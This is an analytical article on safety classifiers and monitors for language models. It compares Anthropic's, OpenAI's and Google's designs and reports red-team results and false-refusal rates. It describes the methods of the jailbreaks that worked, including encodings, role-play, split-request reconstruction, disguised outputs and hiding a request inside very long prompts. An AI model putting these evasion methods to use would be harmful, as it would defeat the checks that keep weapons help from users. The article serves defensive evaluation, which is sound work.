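$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}(y,\,p_k),\qquad p_k=(1-\omega)\,s_k+\omega\max_{j\le k}s_j$$

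The reply has $T$ tokens, and its label $y$ is 1 if the reply as a whole is harmful and 0 otherwise. The classifier's score at token $k$ is $s_k$. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the prediction $p_k$ moves away from the label. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, also trains the classifier to predict text, which helps prevent overfitting.

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Early on, every token's score counts separately, which keeps the learning stable. Later, only the highest score so far counts, which matches how the system behaves in use, where one high score ends the reply.

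Suppose the threshold is 0.6. A reply to the synthesis request might score 0.05 during a bland introduction, then 0.2, then 0.7 when it starts explaining the synthesis, and the system cuts it off. The homework reply might score 0.05, rise to 0.3 when it mentions purifying a product, and fall back to 0.1, so the student gets the whole answer. If the score had risen to 0.65 partway through, she would have lost the rest, even if the next sentence had made it obvious that the reply was about a school experiment. Training on the highest score so far discourages such spikes because one spike in a harmless reply raises the penalty at every later token.

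A system that stops replies partway may still stop them too late. To check, Sharma and colleagues cut each blocked reply at the token where the output classifier would have intervened and asked a language model whether the text before that point was already harmful. The model judged it harmful in 117 of about 10,000 attacks. An output classifier built like the input classifier was more accurate, but the researchers chose a design that was simpler to run token by token as replies streamed.

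### Thousands of hours against a prototype

Anthropic ran its first large human test through the bug bounty company HackerOne. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, and about 183 of them actively took part over two months. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated this estimate on the hours testers reported, so it may be too high.

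No report met the standard for a universal jailbreak. Even after the researchers pooled each person's reports, the best tester had obtained fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions. The questions varied widely in difficulty. When only half the detail was required, four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question and more than 30 contained one to the easiest. Someone might have met the standard if all ten questions had been easy.

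The testers had some advantages over a real attacker. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could find out which of their answers had passed and then try again. But Anthropic paid them for reaching half the detail of an unguarded model, so they had little reason to look for something better. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that a software error had released up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the reply. The researchers did not count this against the classifiers, although a real attacker could have exploited the same error.

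The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The paper reports the partial results, which addresses some of his objection, but it still applies to the headline, which many more people will have read.

A more serious problem is that the prototype refused about 44 per cent of traffic on claude.ai. The result is good evidence that a few hundred motivated people can fail to find a universal jailbreak in a system that refuses this much, but we can't infer much from it about whether a system that customers would tolerate could do as well.

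### The updated classifiers against synthetic attacks

To make the updated system usable, Sharma and colleagues built its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they used before, and trained them only on chemical weapons. They also expanded the part of the constitution that describes permitted content, used more data augmentation and reset the thresholds.

Anthropic tested this system with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, written to extract answers to ten chemical-weapons questions. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The paper reports similarly strong results on a held-out set of 5,681 attacks, whose disguises were not used to augment the training data. No single disguise obtained answers to all ten questions. The grading was stricter on the defence than in the human test, because an answer could count as harmful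 if it covered a quarter, rather than half, of the topics in an unguarded model's answer.

In a sample of 5,000 claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant, but the real increase is almost certainly above zero because classifiers placed on top of a model can only add refusals. The figure excludes the model's own refusals, although Cunningham and colleagues later quoted it as if it were the whole refusal rate.

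Of the harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, the model alone refused 3.6 per cent and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 per cent. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26 per cent of those in the much harder GPQA. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same robustness, so the mistakes seem to arise partly because small models don't handle advanced chemistry very well.

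The classifiers required 23.7 per cent more computing, mostly to read prompts. In the traffic that the researchers sampled, inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and replies about 600, so the input classifier did roughly 97 per cent of the classifiers' reading. When the researchers instead prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a classifier, it used more computing, refused more ordinary traffic and stopped fewer attacks, whether or not they gave it examples or let it reason first.

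These numbers are impressive, but the 10,000 synthetic prompts could not adapt as a person would, by changing the wording after a block and trying again. The researchers also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak dataset, within set limits on false refusals. This inflates the result, though probably not by much, since they had only two thresholds to adjust.

So at first, the version with the good results had not faced the long human test. A third set of classifiers came closest to connecting the two, combining the updated methods with the prototype's broader CBRN constitution. It stopped more of the red-teamers' old prompts than the prototype had, with a false refusal rate of about 1.74 per cent on claude.ai. But as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, the red-teamers had written those prompts to beat a different system. The higher false refusal rate also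 suggests that the earlier figure of 0.38 points was low partly because that version guarded against only one kind of weapon.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried it. Anthropic's main figures cover the 339 participants who cleared at least one level. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

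Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. The second participant's technique needed parts of the answer fed in for the last question and substantial changes for some others. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. The most successful approaches included encodings, role-play, innocent substitutes for dangerous words and prompt injection.

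There is too little data to tell whether the system in the demonstration was weaker than the prototype. If people found one universal jailbreak for every 3,700 hours of work on average, there would be about a 28 per cent chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The two tests also used different questions and rules.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration made things easier for attackers in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in practice it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and updated the defence. Both points are fair, but the 3,700 hours are a total for hundreds of people, most of whom failed, and the winning team needed less than a week.

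Later tests give a better idea of what one person can do against a version with tolerable refusal rates. Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack another system of this design, which guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thresholds that corresponded to a refusal rate of 0.1 per cent on WildChat. In 695,000 queries, the red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. Four of these were jailbreaks that got the model to answer all the questions at half detail, and the red-teamers who found them reported taking an average of 27 hours. An important weakness, which Anthropic's next design corrected, was that the output classifier read the reply without the prompt.

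Usable systems with the same basic design did not match the prototype's clean record. The classifiers still made jailbreaking much harder than refusal training alone did, but a skilled person could manage it with something like a week of work.

### What open guard models learn from

Anthropic does not release its classifiers, but developers can download open classifiers to guard other models. Most of these cover a wide range of harms instead of concentrating on weapons. Meta's Llama Guard family helped establish the approach, and its versions follow the company's main models. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a newer guard model, describes Llama Guard 3 as a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 and Llama Guard 4 as a 12-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 4 Scout that can judge both images and text.

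According to NVIDIA's developer page *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on human-labelled data in several languages, with three parts text-only material to one part with images. The model's categories follow a list of hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons, plus one Meta added for the abuse of tools that run code. Google's ShieldGemma covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment.

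Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is closer to Anthropic's method. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and others synthetic. The Qwen Team divided a written safety policy into detailed categories and had language models generate prompts for each one. They also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as questions about making a bomb and making a cake, so that the classifier would not learn to associate the verb with unsafe prompts. Because their ordinary models rarely produced unsafe answers, they used base models to write them. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels.

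Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. The team trained a strict model and a lenient one, and applied the label to cases the two classified differently. An operator can choose whether to treat these cases as safe or unsafe. Like Anthropic's output classifier, one variant of Qwen3Guard classifies a reply as it streams.

### How they hold up

The Qwen team compared its models with others using the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most harmful prompts and is usually right when it flags one. Qwen3Guard-8B averaged 90.0 across seven English prompt sets, but the team chose whichever treatment of "controversial" worked better on each set. An operator facing unknown traffic has to choose one. With either treatment used throughout, the average falls to about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0. Llama Guard 4 scored 75.9, lower than its predecessor's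 79.4.

Guard models did much worse in an independent test. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts, most of them jailbreaks or harmful requests from public collections. The table compares some of the results with the Qwen team's averages.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught, Young (%) | Harmless prompts allowed, Young (%) | English prompts, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (F1) |
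|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0 | 91.2 | 90.0 (about 86 with a fixed setting) |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0 | 91.8 | 85.8 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 32.2 | 95.9 | 70.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8 | 97.3 | 79.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | not tested | not tested | 75.9 |

Llama Guard 3 performs fairly well in one test but very poorly on Young's set, probably because that set contains many jailbreak templates and Llama Guard mainly detects hazardous content. Meta has a separate small model, Llama Prompt Guard 2, for detecting jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard's policy includes jailbreaks as a separate category.

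Young also wrote 145 new prompts that presented requests as business or research. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0 per cent on public prompts to 33.8 per cent on these, and he suspects that it had learned the style of public tests or even been trained on some of them. The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because more than a third of the public prompts were harmless, while nearly all the new ones were labelled harmful. When only harmful prompts are counted, Qwen3Guard's catch rate still falls, from about 90 per cent on the public ones to between 29 and 36 per cent on the new ones. Llama Guard 3's reported drop of 26 points nearly disappears on this measure, because it caught only about a fifth of the harmful public prompts.

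Some of the new prompts are also questionable tests. One of Young's examples asks what security measures protect against social engineering, which a security manager might want to know, so a guard model that lets it through may be right. He used only single English prompts, and he wrote the new ones himself, expecting them to work. The result is a good reason to distrust scores on public benchmarks, but 33.8 per cent is a poor estimate of how Qwen3Guard would do against real attackers.

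Two of the ten models sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6 per cent of its responses, and one of IBM's Granite models did so in 11.1 per cent. An operator who never shows the guard's output to users would keep them from seeing these answers, but would still have no verdict. Young suggests that guards fine-tuned from chat models may be prone to this. If so, it isn't inevitable, since Qwen3Guard also began as a chat model and he does not report the problem there.

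Young also found that the smaller ShieldGemma beat the larger one by 7.7 points, the reverse of the trend that Anthropic's researchers saw in their own classifiers. But changing the template around the prompt moved the smaller model's score by up to 20.7 points, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of size. Young left out commercial classifiers because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing, so his results can't show whether Anthropic's would have done better on the same prompts.

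OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models that read a written policy at the moment of use and reason about whether the content breaks it. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas a Constitutional Classifier would need new data and retraining. OpenAI based the models on an internal tool that lets it update policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

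The reasoning takes more time and computation, and it does not make the models especially accurate. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3 per cent on OpenAI's internal test with several policies at once, against 43.2 per cent for GPT-5. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. Anthropic similarly found that a small fine-tuned classifier beat a larger model that was only prompted. A model that reads a policy is most useful in the first days of a new threat, before anyone has the data to train a better classifier.

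## Exchange classifiers, activation probes and two-stage screening

The first Constitutional Classifiers judged the prompt and the reply separately. In further testing, Anthropic's researchers found two classes of attack that exploited this separation.

Cunningham and colleagues describe reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer text, so that no single passage looks harmful to the input classifier. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its reply, sometimes so that it only makes sense to someone who has read the prompt. An attacker can combine the two, using the split request to get past the input classifier and the disguised reply to get past the output classifier. Both attacks tend to make the model's answers worse, but by very different amounts.

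### Reading the prompt and the reply together

An exchange classifier judges a response together with the prompt that produced it. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. Then, as the model writes, it scores the whole prompt and the response so far after each batch of tokens. Reprocessing a long prompt for every batch would take a great deal of compute, so the system saves its computations for earlier text and processes only the new tokens.

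Reading the prompt alongside the reply helps against disguised replies because the model can only use a code that the prompt explains or implies, so the classifier also has the key. The benefit against split requests is less obvious, because the input classifier could already see all the pieces. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often become detectable once the model starts to answer. The model has to reassemble the pieces, often in ways that resemble the ciphers the classifiers learned to block.

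The researchers reused their existing input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, giving it the replies as well as the prompts. They dropped the output classifier, although a developer could keep it for extra protection.

Red-teamers then attacked the exchange classifier, with its threshold set so that it had the same refusal rate on WildChat as the older design. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack elicited answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Red-teamers found two in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design, or about half as many per query.

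One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier got the model to answer all eight questions. The person who found it reported spending 100 hours on it, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four such attacks on the older design. This is encouraging, but it is a single case and the hours are self-reported.

The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much, because earlier tests suggested that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers.

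The exchange classifier needed about 50 per cent more compute than the older pair of classifiers because it used a Haiku-sized model, rather than a smaller one, to process replies. Anthropic had already found the older system expensive to run, so its researchers looked for ways to get the same protection at lower cost.

### A cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running an accurate, compute-heavy classifier on all of them is wasteful. In a cascade, a lighter classifier screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious cases to the more accurate one. A false alarm from the first classifier uses some extra compute, but the user still gets an answer if the second classifier clears the exchange. The developer can therefore set a low threshold for the first classifier and let it flag far more traffic than would be acceptable to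 refuse.

For their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned the second-stage classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and used an internal model about a third of its size for the first stage. They set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. At that setting, about 10 per cent of traffic went to the second stage.

To work out the saving, let the cost of running the second-stage classifier on all traffic be 1. The first stage reads everything at a third of the price, and the second stage reads a tenth:

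$$\text{cost}=\tfrac{1}{3}+0.10\times 1\approx 0.43$$

The cascade uses 43 per cent as much compute as running the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77 per cent of that compute (0.33 of 0.43).

The complete system needed 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier, but the cascade accounts for only part of that reduction. The updated second-stage classifier, run on its own, needed a third as much computing as the single exchange classifier. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 calculated above, perhaps because the inputs to that calculation are rounded.

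A cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage fails to escalate, however good the second stage is. In this case, the first stage didn't visibly raise the rate at which red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities. They found five in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as against the exchange classifier, but they took less time to find one, 33 hours on average.

Most of the remaining compute goes to the first stage. Escalating 5 per cent of traffic instead of 10 would only lower the total from 0.43 to 0.38, while a first stage that used no compute would lower it to 0.10.

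### The linear probe

An activation probe adds almost no computation as a first stage, because its inputs are activations that the protected model already computes for every token.

Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, the simplest kind. At each token $t$, it multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$z_t=W^{\top}\psi_t+b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all the model's layers at that token, $W$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant. The score $z_t$ is a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the logit into the probe's estimated probability of harm, which is above 0.5 when the logit is positive.

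An activation probe of this kind takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, where the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single token can get a high score by accident, for example because a word has both a harmless and a dangerous meaning. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

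$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

The average is high only if the exchange looks harmful for a stretch of text. The probe did best when the researchers averaged scores over about 16 tokens, and worse with far fewer or far more. In use, they replace this average with an exponential moving average, which gives the most weight to recent tokens. It works similarly, but the system stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

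### Why the loss spares harmless openings

Each exchange in the training data has one label, but the probe has to score every token, which causes a problem with harmless openings. Suppose two conversations begin with the same paragraph about laboratory glassware, then one turns to making a weapon and the other to washing the glassware. The shared paragraph is labelled "harmful" in the first conversation and "harmless" in the second. If every token counted equally, the probe would minimise its loss by giving the paragraph a 50 per cent probability of harm, even though it is harmless.

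Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to tokens where the probe's own score is high:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The label $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and BCE is the same penalty for wrong predictions as in the older output classifier. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. The sums start once there are 16 tokens to average.

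In the weapons conversation, suppose the probe scores the opening paragraph about glassware at −4 and the instructions that follow at +3. A token in the instructions then has $e^{7}$, or about 1,100, times the weight of a token in the opening. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for scoring the opening as harmless, even though the exchange is labelled harmful.

The same weighting also penalises false alarms heavily. Suppose a harmless conversation has 100 positions with a score of −4 and one with a score of +3. With equal weights, the loss would be only about 0.05, because the mistake would be averaged with 100 correct predictions. With the softmax weights, the mistake gets 92 per cent of the weight and the loss is about 2.8. This penalty is sensible for a classifier that runs while the model is writing, since one high score can cut off the rest of the answer.

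The averaging and the weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. The combination also beat the loss Anthropic had used for its older output classifier, which gradually shifted the emphasis to the highest score so far, and a version that used only the highest score so far from the start of training. Cunningham and colleagues note that this last version can be hard to optimise because the probe learns only from the highest-scoring token.

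### How well the probe works alone

The researchers trained a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about a quarter of their synthetic exchanges; adding more did not help. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, the probe let through fewer attacks than the small first-stage classifier and almost matched the one based on Haiku 4.5. About 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against the probe when it used all the model's layers, and more succeeded when it used fewer.

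This is a strong result for a method that needs almost no extra compute, but one reason not to rely on the probe alone is that it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. Setting every classifier to the same refusal rate on WildChat hides this difference, because few chats in that general collection are about advanced science.

The researchers also cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens. Prompts averaged about 19,300 tokens in the traffic that Sharma and colleagues sampled for the older system, which means many real prompts would be longer than any exchange in this test. Google's results, described below, show that length can greatly affect a probe's performance.

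A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, because its weights apply to that model's activations. A developer therefore has to train a new probe for each new model, whereas a classifier that reads text can guard any model. Training a probe takes little compute, so this is a minor inconvenience.

### Combining the scores

Cunningham and colleagues next tried averaging the probe's logit with that of an external classifier. The average of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the average of two external classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with those of the external classifier, so each caught attacks that the other missed. They chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which inflates the result, but probably only slightly, because equal weights were close to optimal.

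The final system is the one outlined earlier that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its second stage is a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and when the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system blocks an exchange when the final score is above 0, and the probe gives a pharmacology question a score of +2. If the classifier gives the question −3, indicating fairly high confidence that it is harmless, the final score is (0.55 × 2) − (0.45 × 3) = −0.25, and the system answers. If the classifier gives it −1, indicating uncertainty, the final score is (0.55 × 2) − (0.45 × 1) = 0.65, and the system blocks the exchange. The probe's score still counts in the second stage, whereas in an ordinary cascade only the second classifier's score would determine the outcome.

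The trial described earlier, which ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, was a shadow deployment. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores real traffic without acting on it.

The first stage of this cascade uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5 per cent of traffic, so the whole cascade uses about 0.055 times the compute of running the larger classifier on everything. That is roughly an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43, and Cunningham and colleagues report the same factor of eight. On their test data, they could match the larger classifier's robustness with a hundredth of its compute, so they seem to have accepted using more compute in production for a wider margin of safety.

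Anthropic puts the added computing at about 1 per cent, compared with 23.7 per cent for the 2025 system. The 1 per cent figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, which is more expensive than Sonnet 4.5, so the classifiers would probably add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model.

Anthropic also advertises an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. Sharma and colleagues reported the 0.38 per cent figure in 2025, for different traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073 per cent of production traffic, so the like-for-like drop is closer to a third. The final system refuses more than the exchange classifier and the first cascade did, although all these rates are very low.

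### How strong the evidence of improvement is

The table compares the four systems. The 95 per cent Poisson intervals are calculated from the published counts. They give the underlying rates reasonably compatible with the number of vulnerabilities found, assuming each query had the same small, independent chance of success.

| System | Model guarded | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries (95% interval) | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused (%) |
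|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 (0.010 to 0.032) | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.032) | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.021) | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Final system with probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) | 3.5 | 0.050 |

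The newest system has the lowest vulnerability rate of the four, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust. But its rate is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 queries, which is compatible with anything from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries. This range overlaps most of the oldest system's range. If the two systems were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15 per cent chance of finding no more than one of their combined 14 vulnerabilities in the newest.

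The evidence for exchange classification in general is better. Together, the three systems that read whole exchanges had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large in favour of the exchange classifiers would occur about 4 or 5 per cent of the time. The savings in computing are much more certain because they do not depend on a handful of events.

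Red-teamers learn from their failures and reuse what works, so successes tend to cluster and the assumption behind these intervals understates the real uncertainty. Counting queries also treats a careful attack and a trivial variation on it as equal effort. The 198,000 attempts on the final system took an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two attempts a minute.

The tests weren't identical either. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers the old questions and their grading criteria to practise on, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It also shifted more of the money towards universal jailbreaks and added a bonus for answers at least 75 per cent as detailed as an unguarded model's. The better preparation and incentives should have made the later systems easier to break, so those systems may be more robust than their low rates suggest.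 But nobody knows whether the four new questions were easier or harder than the old ones.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours. At the rate in Anthropic's public demonstration of the older classifiers, one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in that time would have been about 63 per cent. The red-teamer who found the only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours, the longest time to a first vulnerability for any of the four systems, but this is also limited evidence because it comes from one person's report.

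Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. Participants in the programme had found none that got the cascade to answer every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. If a bounty programme finds no such jailbreak, that is therefore some evidence of what its participants could do with the time and tools they had, but a poor guide to what the best attackers can do.

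### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI had already deployed a two-stage system for biology in the summer of 2025, first with ChatGPT agent and then with GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that checks whether content is related to biology. If it is, a separate reasoning model classifies the response under OpenAI's biological threat taxonomy, if any category applies, and determines whether the user may see it. The categories range from general scientific explanations to help that has almost no use outside weapons. The system covers all traffic to the GPT-5 reasoning models and checks users' messages, calls to external tools and the final output.

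OpenAI's first-stage filter detects whether an exchange is about biology, whereas Anthropic's probe detects whether it is harmful. Recognising biology is easier, and the filter doesn't have to distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones. But harmless questions, such as biology students' homework, also go to the expensive reasoning model, so the system's running cost depends on how many people ask about biology. Extending it to a subject such as cybersecurity would cost more, because so many people use these models to write code. The filter would also miss an exchange that hides its subject completely, which would never reach the reasoning model.

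For each stage, OpenAI published recall (the share of relevant cases that a classifier catches) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct).

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | tell biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | tell dangerous from other biology, on difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

A wrong flag from the filter only sends a harmless conversation for a second check, so the filter's low precision matters little. The monitor's precision matters more because its wrong flags block legitimate answers, and on this test set more than a third of its flags were wrong. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to get high recall.

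Multiplying the two recall figures gives about 80 per cent, which suggests that the combined system would miss one dangerous exchange in five. This estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary misuse, because OpenAI built the monitor's test set from borderline cases and from jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The filter's 96 per cent recall is for biology in general, and its recall on dangerous biology may be higher or lower. OpenAI took all four figures from its tests for ChatGPT agent, reasoning that GPT-5 used the same classifiers.

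The monitor did much better on jailbreaks that people found in new tests. Participants on Gray Swan's public platform submitted 277 high-quality reports from 28,367 attempts. OpenAI sorted these into six techniques and looked at ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI concluded that the other two had been wrongly graded as successes. In a separate test, 19 red-teamers with biology doctorates reported 46 possible jailbreaks in about 380 hours. Three contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for weapons development, and the monitor would have blocked all three.

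These results show that the monitor adds a great deal to the model's own refusals. They are weaker evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who sees its blocks and works around them. The UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the safeguards, found a jailbreak that got past every layer.

A reasoning model takes time to reach a verdict, so OpenAI has to decide what the user sees in the meantime. For developers on its API, OpenAI may hold back a flagged user's answers until the monitor has cleared them. In other cases it may run the monitor while the model is writing and interrupt the answer if necessary. Holding back the answer is safer but makes the product slower. If the answer is interrupted, the user may already have read something harmful, as with Anthropic's older output classifier.

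### OpenAI's activation classifiers

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's design. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the two larger models, Sol and Terra, have new activation classifiers that cover sensitive domains and can intervene while the model is writing. OpenAI says elsewhere that it added them partly to detect cyber abuse.

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article on a DeepLearning.AI site, outlines how the parts fit together. A fast classifier scans every conversation for information related to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. On Sol and Terra, the activation classifier can also pause a suspicious answer and send it to a separate reasoning model, which releases or withholds it. The pause deals with part of the timing problem, because only users with suspicious answers have to wait.

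According to OpenAI, the cyber safeguards on Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Some of the blocked activity is legitimate, so the safeguards don't necessarily catch ten times more attacks. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has published much more detail about its probes than OpenAI has in its cards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Cybersecurity is hard for any classifier because attackers, defenders and ordinary programmers ask similar questions.

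The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on other kinds of prompts, including some averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A simple linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of the attacks in very long prompts.

For example, suppose a 900,000-token prompt contains a 50-token harmful request. If each harmful token scores +5 and every other token scores −1, the average score is still −1.00 to two decimal places. An attacker can therefore hide the request by adding a large amount of harmless code, without any clever disguise.

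Taking the single highest score solves this problem, but a longer prompt has more tokens that might score highly by accident. One probe that used the highest score caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82 per cent of the harmless ones.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages:

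$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},\qquad \text{score}=\max_t \bar v_t$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is its learned attention weight. Anthropic's probe works similarly in use, since it also averages over a short stretch and acts as soon as any stretch scores too high. Anthropic wanted to stop a reply partway through, while Google wanted to find a short request in a long prompt.

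The table compares the selected probe with the simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. Recall is 100 per cent minus the published miss rate.

| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks caught (%)** | | | |
| Short prompts | 91.4 | 91.4 | 86.3 |
| Very long prompts | 97.0 | 93.9 | 0.9 |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 73.8 | 86.5 | 36.7 |
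| Known jailbreaks | 97.6 | 91.3 | 29.5 |
| Attacks newly disguised by a model | 57.5 | 79.4 | 52.4 |
| **Harmless prompts flagged (%)** | | | |
| Short coding prompts | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Short security questions | 6.7 | 14.1 | 11.4 |
| Conversations about security | 11.5 | 19.7 | 8.2 |

The selected probe is about as good as Flash overall, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It does better on long prompts and known jailbreaks, and worse on conversations that gradually become harmful. It also flags more than twice as many ordinary coding prompts (0.7 per cent, against 0.3 for Flash). This matters because ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, and Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times worse than a missed attack when they set the thresholds.

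The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that perform best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently arrived at probes that take the highest score. Its best design performed about as well as their hand-built one.
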